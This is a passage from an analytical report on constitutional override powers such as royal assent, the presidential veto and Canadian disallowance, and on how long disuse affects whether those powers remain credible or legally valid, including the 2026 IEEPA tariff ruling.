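| Two tolerated crossings, then one override | 7% | 0.25 | No |
| Two tolerated crossings, then three overrides | 59% | 0.61 | Yes |

While the governed party stays within the limits that the power enforces, it can't learn whether the holder would use the power, because resolute and reluctant holders behave the same way. Fifty years without a crossing therefore leave its estimate of that probability unchanged. The estimate falls when the holder tolerates a crossing, and it falls most the first time. Fraser's warning to Kerr that the power would be gone forever if he let the moment pass was an exaggerated version of this argument.

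Repairing the damage can take more effort than preventing it. One override restores restraint after a single tolerated crossing, but after two crossings the holder needs three overrides. The exact count depends on the numbers chosen. If reluctant holders almost never acted, a single override would be nearly conclusive proof of resolve and would be enough.

### New holders, short memories and rising costs

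The example so far has had one permanent holder and observers who forget nothing. If a new holder takes over and observers treat the newcomer as a fresh draw from the same population, p goes back to 0.55, whether the predecessor was weak or firm. In practice, observers probably learn about the office as well as the person, since one governor-general's inaction may suggest that any governor-general would find it hard to act. If they give the old record half the weight when they judge the newcomer, one tolerated crossing leaves p at about 0.41, which is only just enough.

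Replacing the holder of a power is more dangerous when the governed party chooses the successor. Suppose a prime minister picks cautious people, so that only a quarter of new holders are resolute. Then p starts at about 0.38, and the power no longer restrains the prime minister, even though nobody has overstepped. Morrice James feared this would happen with Australian governors-general after 1975.

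As memories fade, p also drifts back towards its starting point. If a power's last use impressed everyone, p falls slowly from 0.77 towards 0.55. Quiet years do weaken the power in this case, but only for governed parties whose b/L lies between those two figures. If the holder was humiliated, p rises again as people forget. Where p settles depends on what people assume about a power they have never seen used. If they assume it is obsolete, p could settle far below 0.55.

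Disuse does the most damage in this model if c rises with time, either because an unwritten rule forms against using the power or because the holder loses the means to carry it out. If the harm from a crossing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and c starts at 45, the holder at first acts on 55 percent of crossings. If c then rises by one point a year, that share falls to 40 percent after 15 years, even if no crossings occur in that time.

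The governed party responds to its own estimate of p rather than to the true probability, so a power can go on deterring people for years after its holder has become unable or unwilling to use it, until somebody tests it. The governed party can also make the opposite mistake. Whitlam was overconfident because his estimate of p was much too low.

An override also succeeds only if other people carry out the holder's decision. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful politicians ever obey constitutional rules that get in their way. He argues that pointing to the courts only moves the question to why politicians obey judges. If the holder would act with probability 0.55 and officials would then comply with probability 0.7, the effective p is about 0.39, slightly too low to restrain the governed party. That party might therefore cross the line even when it knows the holder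 is resolute, if it thinks the officials are on its side.

### Formal and real authority

The threat model assumes that the holder always knows when someone has crossed the line. Often the holder knows much less than the governed party, which can make an override right ineffective even when using it would do the holder almost no harm. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control) with this problem in mind.

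The model has a superior, a subordinate and a set of possible projects that look identical until someone studies them. At least one would be so bad that nobody wants to choose blindly. The subordinate's efforts to study the projects succeed with probability e, and the superior's with probability E. If the superior learns which is which, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate does, the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because on average that is better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

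If a superior succeeds 60 percent of the time and a subordinate succeeds 50 percent of the time, the subordinate controls 20 percent of decisions. If the superior becomes busier and her success rate drops to 20 percent, while the subordinate's rises to 70 percent, the subordinate controls 56 percent of decisions, even though the superior's formal rights have not changed.

The subordinate puts in more effort because the superior is less likely to overrule the result. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always give its managers somewhat more people to supervise than they can handle. An overstretched manager can't interfere much, and her subordinates know it. Announcing that she planned to spend her afternoons playing golf would not have the same effect, because nobody would believe she would stay away. Urgency also reduces the superior's control. When a project is valuable only for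 a short time, checking it uses up some of that time, so the superior looks briefly and approves.

This reasoning applies when the subordinate's job is to discover something, but not to embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer supervision improves behaviour. Many override rights cover both kinds of situation. A minister may want an agency to use its own judgement about difficult cases and never to take bribes, but the amount of supervision that helps prevent bribery could interfere with the agency's judgement.

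Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement much like a reserve power. The subordinate may start a project without permission, and the superior may stop it later at a cost. She stops it only when her gain would exceed that cost, which is the same threshold as H greater than c. Their political example is a president whom the legislature can remove only through impeachment. Subordinates show more initiative under this arrangement than if they needed approval for everything, and the superior keeps more control than if she gave up the decision completely. Attaching a cost to overrides can therefore make sense, provided that the superior can tolerate the mistakes that are too small to justify one.

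### Promises not to overrule

A superior who wants her subordinates to show initiative would like to promise not to interfere, but she can break that promise. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assume that a superior can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so no contract inside an organisation can transfer the right to decide. She can delegate it only informally, through an understanding that both sides keep because each has something to lose by breaking it.

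Suppose that overruling a decision today would gain the superior 10, and that the subordinate's initiative is worth 3 a year to her as long as the subordinate trusts her promise not to overrule. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 3 a year forever is worth 30 now, so she lets the decision stand. If overruling would gain her 40, she overrules and accepts the loss of trust. The promise raises by 30 the gain she needs before overruling is worthwhile. Such promises weaken near the end of a term. If the relationship has only two years left, the same initiative is worth only about 5, and she overrules the first decision too.

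Deterrence requires the governed party to believe that the holder will act, so a promise never to interfere would conflict with it. Aghion and Tirole suggest a compromise in which the superior builds a reputation for overruling only in important matters. This works only if the superior is patient and deals with many subordinates, since in a single encounter she would overrule whenever she knew better. It also requires some agreement about what is important, because an override will look like a broken promise if the subordinate thinks the matter is minor and the superior does not.

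Outsiders can't easily distinguish a superior who keeps such a promise from one who has lost control, because either may go for years without overruling anybody. But the two would behave very differently in an emergency. The first knows what her subordinates are doing and chooses to leave them alone, while the second approves their proposals because she has no idea whether they are any good.

### Why the record of use is a poor guide

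Aghion and Tirole considered measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warned that the count would need correcting, because a subordinate who expects a refusal does not make the proposal.

How often the governed party crosses the line should be a better guide to a power's force than how often the power is used, since a party that no longer fears the power should cross more often. But crossings are hard to count, because ministers rarely record what they decided not to try, and where the line is vague, each side will describe the same act differently. The governed party may also never have wanted to cross the line. British prime ministers who lose elections may resign because the monarch could dismiss them, as Lord Armstrong believed, or because their party and officials would quickly desert them, and their resignations fit both explanations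 equally well.

A better test would compare similar occasions on which the threat was stronger or weaker, or look at what governed parties did after a holder backed down. Dismissals and refusals of royal assent are too rare for such a test, so political scientists have made the most progress by studying a similar power that its holders use often.

### What presidential vetoes show

An American president may veto a bill, and the veto stands unless two-thirds of each house of Congress vote to override it. In this report's terms, the president is the holder and Congress is the governed party. Cameron counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992 in *The Presidential Veto*, a review of the research, about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills passed while the president's opponents controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20 percent.

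Veto totals can mislead because they count every veto equally. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed a bill for the relief of one child's legal guardian, and the veto stood with hardly anyone noticing. That month he also vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, which rewrote American labour law, and Congress overrode that veto within three days.

How often a power is used also depends heavily on how much the two sides disagree. Cameron finds an average of about 3.5 vetoes in each two-year Congress since 1950 when the president's party was in control, and more than 12 when control was divided. These figures leave out private bills and vetoes after Congress had gone home. The difference doesn't mean that the power itself more than tripled in strength. In the standard theory, a veto happens when Congress misjudges what the president will accept, or when both sides gamble on the override vote. If each side knew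 exactly what the other would do, Congress would adjust its bills in advance and there would be few vetoes.

Every president has had the veto, so researchers can't measure these silent adjustments by comparing presidents who have it with presidents who don't. Cameron calls this the "no institutional variation" problem. He suggests comparing American states, whose governors have different veto powers, but few researchers had done so when he wrote. Researchers still didn't know whether the veto makes Congress more moderate overall.

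Researchers have therefore concentrated on spoken threats, which vary from bill to bill. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, followed 443 bills from 1945 to 1992 and found veto threats against 106 of them. They checked whether Congress had changed the parts the president objected to. Congress conceded nothing on 33 of the threatened bills, something on 63 and everything on 10. Presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress had conceded nothing.

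These raw counts probably understate the effect of threats. The sample includes every veto of a reasonably significant bill but only a selection of the bills that presidents signed, so it overrepresents the threats that won no concessions, all of which ended in vetoes. It also leaves out bills that never passed, including any that Congress dropped because of a threat. But a president may prefer to threaten bills that Congress was likely to soften anyway, in which case the threat had little to do with some of the concessions.

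Cameron and colleagues used the same bills to compare two theories of how threats work. In the first, a president makes a public vow and would suffer for breaking it, so Congress knows the vow is serious. In the second, the threat is just a message about what the president might accept. Some presidents who would sign the bill as it stands send the same message to get a better one, and the bluff works because Congress can't tell them from presidents who would veto it. This mix of presidents resembles the mixture of resolute and reluctant holders.

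The second theory fitted the data much better. After adjusting for how the sample was built, the researchers estimated that in about 53 percent of cases Congress gave the president part of what he wanted and he signed, which should never happen under the first theory. Accepting a partial concession is evidently a normal way to end a dispute, so not every such compromise should be counted as a tolerated crossing.

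Hassell and Kernell came closer to a controlled comparison in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (2016). They studied 989 riders from 1985 to 2008, some threatened with a veto and some not. Riders are extra provisions that Congress attaches to annual spending bills because a president can hardly refuse to fund the government. According to their summary, *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016), a threat raised the chance that Congress would remove a rider before final passage from 18 to 58 percent, after allowing for other differences between the riders.

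This is strong evidence that threats change behaviour, though presidents chose which riders to threaten. Congress also wrote the unthreatened riders knowing that the president could veto them, so their 18 percent removal rate doesn't show how many would be removed if there were no veto. The comparison measures the added effect of a threat, but it can't isolate the effect of merely having the power, which is already included in both figures.

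Hassell and Kernell also found that veto threats had little or no effect in the House of Representatives and worked mainly through the Senate, where a determined minority can block a bill. The president's allies there learn from a threat what to fight for. In the model, the governed party is a single actor weighing its chances, but some members of Congress want the president to win. The possibility of dismissal in 1975 likewise encouraged Whitlam's opponents more than it restrained him.

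### When presidents back down

The worked example depends on the claim that failing to respond when a limit is crossed destroys credibility. Jarvis (2016), in *The Bait and Switch*, reports evidence for this from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency. In 1958 he failed to carry out a veto threat. Congress then revived proposals that earlier threats had killed, and paid less attention to his wishes on new ones. It began to respect his threats again only after he had vetoed a number of bills.

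This is very close to the pattern in the model, including the slow recovery. But the 1958 elections may also explain the change. Cameron points out that Eisenhower faced a large and active Democratic opposition after them. With more seats, Democrats had good reason to be bolder whatever they thought of his credibility, and he would have had more bills to veto. The timing makes it hard to say how much of the change came from the abandoned threat.

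Other presidents have behaved as if their reputation for using the power mattered. Franklin Roosevelt sometimes asked his staff to find him something to veto, as a reminder to Congress. Cameron summarises work by Nolan McCarty which suggests that presidents gain most from vetoing bills early in a term, when a tough reputation will be useful for longest. Congress knows this and sends new presidents fewer bills that they would want to reject. McCarty found support for the idea in the timing of vetoes. If he is right, a new holder of the power may get a period of deference without doing anything to earn it.

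Congress may also want a veto. An opposition majority may send the president a popular bill shortly before an election, expecting a veto that will make him look extreme. In the model, L then becomes a gain, so a higher p makes crossing more attractive. Of the 54 veto threats by Bill Clinton that Jarvis followed to an outcome, Congress passed the bill without real concessions in 24 cases, and Clinton vetoed 22 of those bills. It would be a mistake to count all 22 as failures of deterrence, because in at least some cases Congress was not trying to avoid a veto.

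Presidents can veto this often partly because c is low. Rice and Kernell (2019), in *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs*, cite an estimate that a major veto lowers a president's approval rating by about two percentage points. They also collected 36 survey questions asking whether a president should carry out a particular threat. On average 39 percent said yes and 48 percent said no, but in the surveys that recorded party loyalty, support averaged 54 percent among the president's own party and 29 percent among the opposition. Most of the disapproval comes from people who were unlikely to vote for him. Kerr's single use of the dismissal power ended his career, so a governor-general has far stronger reasons than a president to avoid having a threat tested. Presidential threats are therefore probably much easier to believe.

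The longest recent period without a veto came under George W. Bush. By mid-2006 he had issued about 140 veto threats, by some counts, but had not vetoed a bill. Congress, which his own party controlled for most of that time, had removed many of the provisions he objected to, but not all. Jarvis notes that one member of Congress complained as early as 2002 that the threats "just don't mean anything anymore". Bush had let some bills become law despite his threats, and at least some members had adjusted their estimate of p.

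George W. Bush's veto power still worked after he had gone five years without using it. In 2008 he vetoed a bill to stop the CIA from using waterboarding, and Congress tried and failed to override him. Five years is short compared with the three centuries since a British monarch last refused assent, and Bush's predecessors had vetoed bills regularly. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* counts 37 of 45 presidents who have used the veto, so each new president inherits a power that people have seen in operation. A president also needs the support of only slightly more than a third of one chamber to sustain a veto. A monarch who refused assent would have no such rule to rely on if most of Parliament objected.

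## How disuse can harden into a rule against use

An American president can go five years without vetoing a bill and then veto one, because hardly anyone thinks presidents ought not to use the veto. The British monarch's veto went unused for so long that people came to think the monarch ought not to use it. In the threat model, a rule against use raises c, the downside of using the power, because the holder has to justify breaking the rule as well as the decision itself.

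Lawyers often call this change atrophy. Green (2019), in *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?*, compares an unused constitutional power to a muscle wasted from lack of exercise, and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule titled a 2012 article *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers*. The metaphor misleads in one respect, because a muscle shrinks whatever its owner believes, while a rule against using a legal power can form only if people change their minds about using it. The text that grants the power stays the same.

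Disuse usually hardens into a rule against use after the holder of a power has repeatedly had occasion to use it and didn't. The holder and the governed party come to believe that the holder is obliged to hold back, and somebody gives a reason for this restraint. Other people then make arrangements that depend on it. Ivor Jennings's test for a convention covers the precedents, the belief and the reason, but leaves out reliance, which does the most to make a rule hard to reverse.

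Disuse alone is weak evidence of a rule against using a power. Issacharoff and Morrison, in *Constitution by Convention*, argue that courts should give legal weight to long-settled practice, but they accept that some settled habits are convenient but not binding. Disuse also counts for more when the holder had a real occasion to act, as when a king objects to a bill but does not veto it.

Belief is harder to establish, because a holder who feels bound and one who is merely cautious both do nothing. Investigators therefore rely on what officials said, and much of that comes from people whom the power would restrain. Bowden argued that the royal veto was dead by quoting a Canadian government and Asquith, a British prime minister, but a veto could have stopped either government's bills. A similar statement from a monarch would be much better evidence, because the monarch would be giving up a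 power.

The reason for the rule determines how far it extends. *A Theory of Constitutional Norms* likens conventions to etiquette, which turns a vague idea such as politeness into particular acts. In the same way, the convention on royal assent turns the general principle that elected ministers should govern into a specific requirement for what a monarch must do with a bill. But if a convention exists to serve a principle, people can argue for an exception wherever following it would defeat that principle. Twomey's view that the monarch might still refuse assent to protect fundamental constitutional principles is an argument of this kind.

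### Canada's veto over its provinces

All of this can be checked against the long record of disallowance, a power in Canada's constitution of 1867. A province must send each new Act promptly to the governor general, and the federal cabinet may annul it within one year, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Disallowance* explains. Disallowance is an override right, but it is not a reserve power, because the cabinet makes the decision. The governments it overrides have their own elected legislatures.

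Federal cabinets once used it freely. Dalwood (2024), in *Original Powers*, reproduces counts by the constitutional scholar Richard Albert:

| Period | Provincial Acts disallowed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1867–1896 | 65 | 2.2 |
| 1896–1920 | 31 | 1.3 |
| 1920–1943 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Since 1943 | 0 | 0 |

These figures add up to 112, which is also the total in The Canadian Encyclopedia. Green gives 121, and Dalwood repeats that number alongside the counts that contradict it. The correct total is almost certainly 112, and 121 looks like the same number with two digits swapped.

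John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, used disallowance the most. His governments and those of Alexander Mackenzie and Wilfrid Laurier disallowed many laws from Manitoba and British Columbia, and the practice became a grievance in western Canada, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019). Cabinets objected to some laws as unconstitutional and to others as contrary to federal policy or to "reason, justice and natural equity". After Macdonald, cabinets stopped disallowing laws merely for being unjust. Later prime ministers also began to refuse requests for disallowance when a court could decide whether the province had the authority to pass the law.

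Prime ministers had started to say that courts should settle these disputes while they were still disallowing about one Act a year, so the reason for restraint came before the long abstention. Use of the power of disallowance became rare after 1911 but revived after Alberta elected a Social Credit government in 1935. In 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether the power still existed and found that it "remains in full vigour".

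The federal government last used the power in 1943, against an Alberta law restricting land deals with "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a religious minority. Green points out that the government objected because it believed only Ottawa could make wartime laws about enemy aliens, not because it was defending the Hutterites' rights.

The Supreme Court mentioned the power again in 1981, saying that disallowance was still open in law but had "fallen into disuse". In 1986 it attributed the disuse to the courts having "emerged as the ultimate umpires of the federal system". Neither remark decided a dispute over disallowance, because no cabinet had tried to use it, but both make it difficult to argue that the power has lost its legal force.

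The 1981 remark came in a case about the difference between law and convention. The federal government wanted to ask Britain to change Canada's constitution and hand over control of it, but only two of the ten provinces had approved the plan. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference*, the court ruled that Ottawa could legally go ahead without the provinces, but that doing so where their powers were affected would breach a convention. Although Ottawa had won the legal argument, it met the provinces again in November, accepted a compromise and got the agreement of every province except Quebec. The timing suggests that the convention had real force, even though the court would not enforce it.

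#### Albert's case that the power is spent

Albert argues that disallowance has suffered "constitutional desuetude". Albert's *Los métodos de la reforma informal* defines this as a written rule ceasing to bind political actors after they have consciously left it unused for a long time and publicly repudiated it. The text stays in place, but politicians no longer treat the rule as available.

Disallowance has easily gone unused for long enough to meet the time requirement. The disuse also looks conscious, since politicians negotiated over the power's abolition in 1971 and a prime minister discussed its use in 1975. As evidence of repudiation, Albert cites a Senate committee that in 1980 called the power exhausted and "incompatible with a genuine federation". Provincial governments have also said that the power is no longer usable. Albert adds that Ottawa no longer needs the power, because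 it can challenge a provincial law in court or ask judges for an opinion on it.

James Ross Hurley had reached the opposite conclusion in a 1996 book, well before Albert's 2014 article. He reasoned that a convention needs the agreement of everyone it binds, and that the federal government had consistently rejected the provinces' view. No prime minister had declared the power obsolete. Pierre Trudeau, the last to discuss it by Hurley's account, said in 1975 that he would use it only in "rare cases", which promised restraint but reserved the right to act.

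Dalwood finds further support for Hurley in the constitutional negotiations. In 1971 the federal government was willing to abolish disallowance as part of the Victoria Charter, a package that also contained a list of rights, but Quebec rejected it. Ten years later the provinces insisted on a notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature pass a law in spite of certain constitutional rights. Peter Russell reports in his history of the negotiations that Trudeau then withdrew his offer to give up disallowance. Trudeau evidently thought the power was worth keeping, if only for bargaining.

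This is strong evidence against Albert on repudiation. The provinces and a Senate committee repudiated the power, but the provinces are subject to it and the committee did not speak for the cabinet. Dalwood goes too far, though, in concluding that disallowance must keep its force for as long as the notwithstanding clause does. Even if two provisions survive the same negotiation, one can lose its force before the other, especially if politicians ignore it and use the other.

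#### What Jennings's test shows

The one-year deadline makes the precedents unusually clear. The federal cabinet has a year to disallow each provincial Act, and cabinets have let every such opportunity pass since 1943, including some serious ones. In June 2019, for example, Quebec banned certain public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and critics called on Ottawa to disallow the law. The columnist Chantal Hébert called disallowance the "nuclear option" because it could inflame opinion in Quebec. Ottawa did not disallow the law before the deadline.

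The provinces believe that convention bars Ottawa from using the power, but Ottawa has never agreed. Its restraint over Quebec could reflect a sense of constitutional duty or fear of losing votes there, and the restraint alone does not show which. The reason for restraint supports a convention much more strongly. Peter Hogg argued that courts can decide whether a provincial law is constitutional and voters can decide whether it is wise, which leaves the federal cabinet nothing to judge. He concluded that convention had "probably" nullified the power.

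Hogg's "probably" seems right for ordinary provincial laws. His reason is weaker when a province has used the notwithstanding clause to keep judges from striking down a law, which is when Dalwood wants Ottawa to act. Voters can still remove the provincial government, but the law may harm a minority too small to vote the government out. The Centre for Constitutional Studies suggests another exception for a province that tries to secede illegally, and thinks any other use is extremely unlikely.

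Albert and his critics disagree less than they appear to. Albert accepts that disallowance remains in the text and is "theoretically useable", but says that the political consequences of using it have become intolerable. He is describing a power that is still legally valid but politically unusable. A cabinet that disallowed an Act now would probably win in court but could still be forced to retreat.

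Disallowance became harder to use partly because governments came to rely on its disuse. Provinces planned on the assumption that only a court could strike down their laws, and the federal government built its own practice around litigation. If Ottawa revived disallowance, it would have to explain why it had not gone to court as usual. The longer an alternative works, the stranger it seems to revive the old power, even if nobody has promised not to use it.

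### When courts treat disuse as repeal

Albert took the word "desuetude" from an older doctrine about ordinary laws, under which a statute can lapse through long neglect without the legislature repealing it. Few courts in the English-speaking world accept the doctrine, and those that do require much more than the passage of time.

Scottish courts apply desuetude, the doctrine that a statute can lose its force without being repealed, to Acts of the old Scottish Parliament, which ended with the union of 1707. In *M'Ara v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1913), Lord Dunedin held that neglect was not enough and that people must have followed a contrary practice for so long that it amounted to a rival law. Acts passed since the union stay in force until Parliament repeals them.

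West Virginia's highest court adopted a rule that criminal statutes can lapse through disuse in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), a case about a lawyer who had offered to forgo criminal charges if an embezzler repaid the money. Under the court's test, a criminal statute lapses only if it forbids something that is not wrong in itself, people have broken it openly and widely for a long time, and officials have conspicuously declined to enforce it.

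Legal powers do not usually lapse through disuse. In *Ashford v Thornton* (1818), an English court accepted that a man accused of murder could still demand trial by battle, a medieval procedure that had been obsolete for centuries. His accuser declined to fight, and Parliament abolished the procedure the following year. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the United States Supreme Court considered laws from the 1870s that required restaurants in Washington to serve customers of every race. Officials had ignored the laws for decades, but the court held that a failure to enforce a law does not repeal it. If it did, officials could in effect repeal laws by ignoring them.

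The best argument for desuetude in criminal law is that it is unfair to prosecute people who had no reason to expect it. That argument applies poorly to powers that one government body holds over another. Issacharoff and Morrison note that the law protects settled expectations so that private people can arrange their lives, and that government bodies have no comparable interest. They instead defend settled practice in government because it lets institutions work together without renegotiating every question.

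Dunedin's requirement of a contrary practice is more useful here. Disuse alone leaves the question open, but regular use of a different procedure for the same problem shows how that problem is now handled. Canada's federal government did this when it took its disputes with the provinces to court instead of disallowing provincial laws. By this standard, disallowance has decayed further than the dismissal power had in Australia in 1975, because nobody there had developed another way to remove a prime minister who would neither resign nor call an election.

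### Half a century without a tariff

American courts that refuse to let a statute lapse through disuse will still count disuse against a power when they aren't sure it ever existed. The most important recent example is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down much of Donald Trump's tariff programme on 20 February 2026.

Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among many other things. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then put a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a tariff of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. Six of the nine justices said that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

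Chief Justice John Roberts found it "telling" that no president had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs in its half century of existence. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, which relied on the major questions doctrine. The doctrine requires a president who claims an extraordinary power to point to clear authorisation from Congress. But all six justices in the majority joined a later passage that relied on disuse at least as strongly. There, Roberts wrote that the fact that no president had found such a power in IEEPA was "strong evidence that it does not exist".

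Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine unnecessary. She noted that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction combine to authorise 99 actions, and that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. When Congress had clearly let presidents impose tariffs, it had set limits, such as a 15 percent maximum rate or a 150-day time limit. An unlimited tariff power in IEEPA would have made those limits pointless.

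Kagan then turned to past practice. All eight presidents who held office between 1977 and 2024 had used IEEPA for other purposes and relied on other statutes for tariffs. Roberts treated the novelty of using IEEPA for tariffs as one reason to demand clearer words from Congress, while Kagan thought the practice confirmed her reading of the text.

#### How much can silence prove?

Litman (2017), in *Debunking Antinovelty*, had attacked this kind of reasoning nine years earlier. She traced it to a 1992 case in which the Supreme Court merely observed that a federal statute was unlike any other. Five years later the court argued that if earlier Congresses had avoided a "highly attractive power", they probably thought they did not have it. By 2010 it was treating a lack of precedent as the "most telling indication" of a constitutional problem, a phrase Roberts drew on again in the tariff case.

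Litman's main objection is that Congress doesn't use every power it has. Laws are hard to pass, and legislators respond to the problems of their own time. A law may be new because the problem is new or because earlier attempts failed for unrelated reasons.

Litman's objection has less force in the tariff case. A president can impose a tariff by proclamation, without winning a vote. Earlier presidents also wanted tariffs, on products from car tires to washing machines, and accepted the limits and investigations that other statutes required. If they had believed that IEEPA let them skip those requirements, at least one of them would probably have tried to use it. But none of them wanted tariffs on nearly all imports from nearly every country, so her point about changing conditions still has some force.

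A simple calculation shows how much depends on the appeal of the power. Suppose that before looking at the record, a judge thinks it equally likely that the power exists and that it doesn't. If each president who had the power would have used it with probability 0.3, the chance that eight in a row would leave it alone is

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

and the judge should now put the probability that the power exists at about 5 percent. If each would have used it with probability only 0.05, the chance of eight abstentions is about 0.66, and the judge should go down only to 40 percent. Even the first result overstates the evidence, because presidents inherit legal advice from their predecessors. Eight presidents following one old opinion are closer to a single witness than to eight.

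The justices also disagreed about how long the power had gone unused. IEEPA took its wording from an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Richard Nixon imposed a temporary 10 percent surcharge on many imports in 1971, and his lawyers later defended it under that Act. An appeals court agreed with them in 1975. Clarence Thomas, dissenting in 2026, thought this put the meaning of the wording beyond doubt, because Congress reused it soon afterwards. Roberts replied that Nixon had first relied on other statutes, that the surcharge lasted less than five months, and that one lower court's ruling had not settled what the words meant. As with the Victorian precedents that Byers missed in 1975, the argument from disuse depended on which earlier acts counted as uses.

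Because presidents had not used the power, the court inferred that Congress had never granted it. It did not hold that they had lost the power through disuse. This distinction protects a power that the text plainly confers, such as Canada's power of disallowance, however long it goes unused. For the holder of an ambiguous power, though, the practical effect may be much the same. If a president had imposed a small tariff under IEEPA in 1985 and nobody had challenged it, Trump would have had a better case.

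#### When use creates a power

In 2014 the same court had relied on past practice in reading a presidential power broadly. The American constitution lets a president fill a vacancy without the Senate's approval during "the Recess of the Senate", which could mean only the break between annual sessions or also a break within one. Presidents had made appointments during both. Justia's *Nat’l Labor Relations Bd. v. Canning* (2014) records that the court put "significant weight" on this history and held that the power covered both kinds of break, if they were long enough.

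President Obama still lost the case, because a three-day break was too short. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Noel Canning*, the court had found no appointment made during a break of less than ten days within a session. Because of this disuse, it presumed that any shorter break was too short for an appointment, but left room for an exception in a very unusual emergency. The court also relied on the same historical record to expand the power in another respect.

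Antonin Scalia agreed that the appointments were invalid but objected to the method. He compared it to adverse possession, the rule by which someone who occupies land for long enough can become its owner. Roberts, Thomas and Samuel Alito joined his opinion, as SCOTUSblog's *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* notes. Roberts objected in 2014 to presidents gaining power through practice, and in 2026 he counted a lack of practice against them. The two positions are reasonably consistent because both limit the president. A court that let presidents gain power through use and lose it through disuse would reward assertive presidents and penalise restrained ones.

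Barrett's votes seem harder to reconcile, but they are compatible if disuse is informative only when the holder of a power had a reason to use it. In a 2024 gun-control case, she criticised a "use it or lose it" view of legislative power because it assumes that early American legislatures regulated everything they could. The Volokh Conspiracy argued that her criticism should extend to later periods as well. Yet in 2026 she joined both passages that counted disuse against the president. Early legislatures may have seen no problem with guns that needed a law, while presidents since 1977 had repeatedly wanted tariffs.

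### Who may let a power lapse?

The democratic case for letting an old power lapse is simple when it is used to override elected officials. No living Canadian voted for disallowance in 1867. Formal repeal failed in 1971 because Quebec rejected a large package of which repeal was a small part. If only formal amendment could retire the power, it would remain usable because of a disagreement about other things. A convention against using it lets Canadians retire it without reopening the whole constitution.

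Issacharoff and Morrison offer a more practical defence. They argue that institutions work out arrangements over many years, and judges often can't see everything that went into them. Courts should therefore presume that a settled practice is permissible and look harder at departures from it. But they do not want practice to bind institutions too rigidly, and they doubt that courts could hold institutions to a settlement those institutions no longer wanted. On their account, if there were a convention against using a power, a holder could still revive it but would have to justify doing so.

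In *Against Constitution by Convention*, Saikrishna Prakash rejects the whole approach. He describes politicians as "fleeting agents" of the people and sees no reason why repeating an improper act should give them powers that nobody granted them. He is writing about powers gained through use, but the objection applies equally to powers lost through inaction. A cabinet holds the power of disallowance on behalf of others. If it could extinguish that power by ignoring it, it would amend the constitution without anyone's consent and bind every later cabinet.

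Dalwood adds that citizens also lose a way to challenge how their constitution works. People who dislike it can appeal to neglected parts of the text, and she thinks the text must stay available for that purpose. This is a good reason to let people argue for an old power, but a weaker reason for a cabinet to use one suddenly, because the other side has organised its affairs around the power not being used and has had no chance to vote on the change.

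The democratic argument for letting an unused power lapse depends heavily on whom the power protects. The lapse of a monarch's veto benefits elected ministers, whom voters can remove, but the lapse of a power to protect minorities may benefit the majority it was meant to restrain. Some of the framers of the 1867 constitution wanted disallowance to protect minorities, although cabinets seldom used it that way and did not do so in the last case. Courts have since taken over most of that work. The argument for giving up disallowance is therefore strong where courts can still protect minorities, and much less convincing where a legislature has prevented them from doing so.

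A rule that powers lapse through disuse would also encourage unnecessary interventions. Franklin Roosevelt's search for something to veto did little harm, but a cabinet that annulled a provincial law every decade to preserve its power would harm people who had done nothing to provoke it. Holders can preserve a power with much less harm by objecting when someone claims it is obsolete. Trudeau's remark about "rare cases" annulled no law, and Hurley could still cite it two decades later as evidence that Ottawa had not given up the power.

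## How dormant powers return, and how using one can end it

No Canadian cabinet has tried to revive disallowance, so nobody has tested Albert's claim that the power has lost its force. He made a similar claim about another Canadian override, the notwithstanding clause, but provinces have since used it repeatedly. Officeholders in three other countries have also used powers that people had thought defunct or had never seen used. Iceland's president refused to sign a law in 2004, the Grand Duke of Luxembourg refused to approve one in 2008, and a British minister blocked a Scottish bill in 2023. Only the Grand Duke lost his power as a result.

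### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, lets a legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain rights. Brosseau and Dodsworth (2024), in *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter*, a briefing for Canada's Parliament, explain that legislatures can override freedoms such as religion and expression, legal rights such as protection from arbitrary detention, and equality rights. They can't override the right to vote or language rights. The declaration must appear in an Act, and it lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. The legislature holds this power over the courts, which could otherwise strike the law down.

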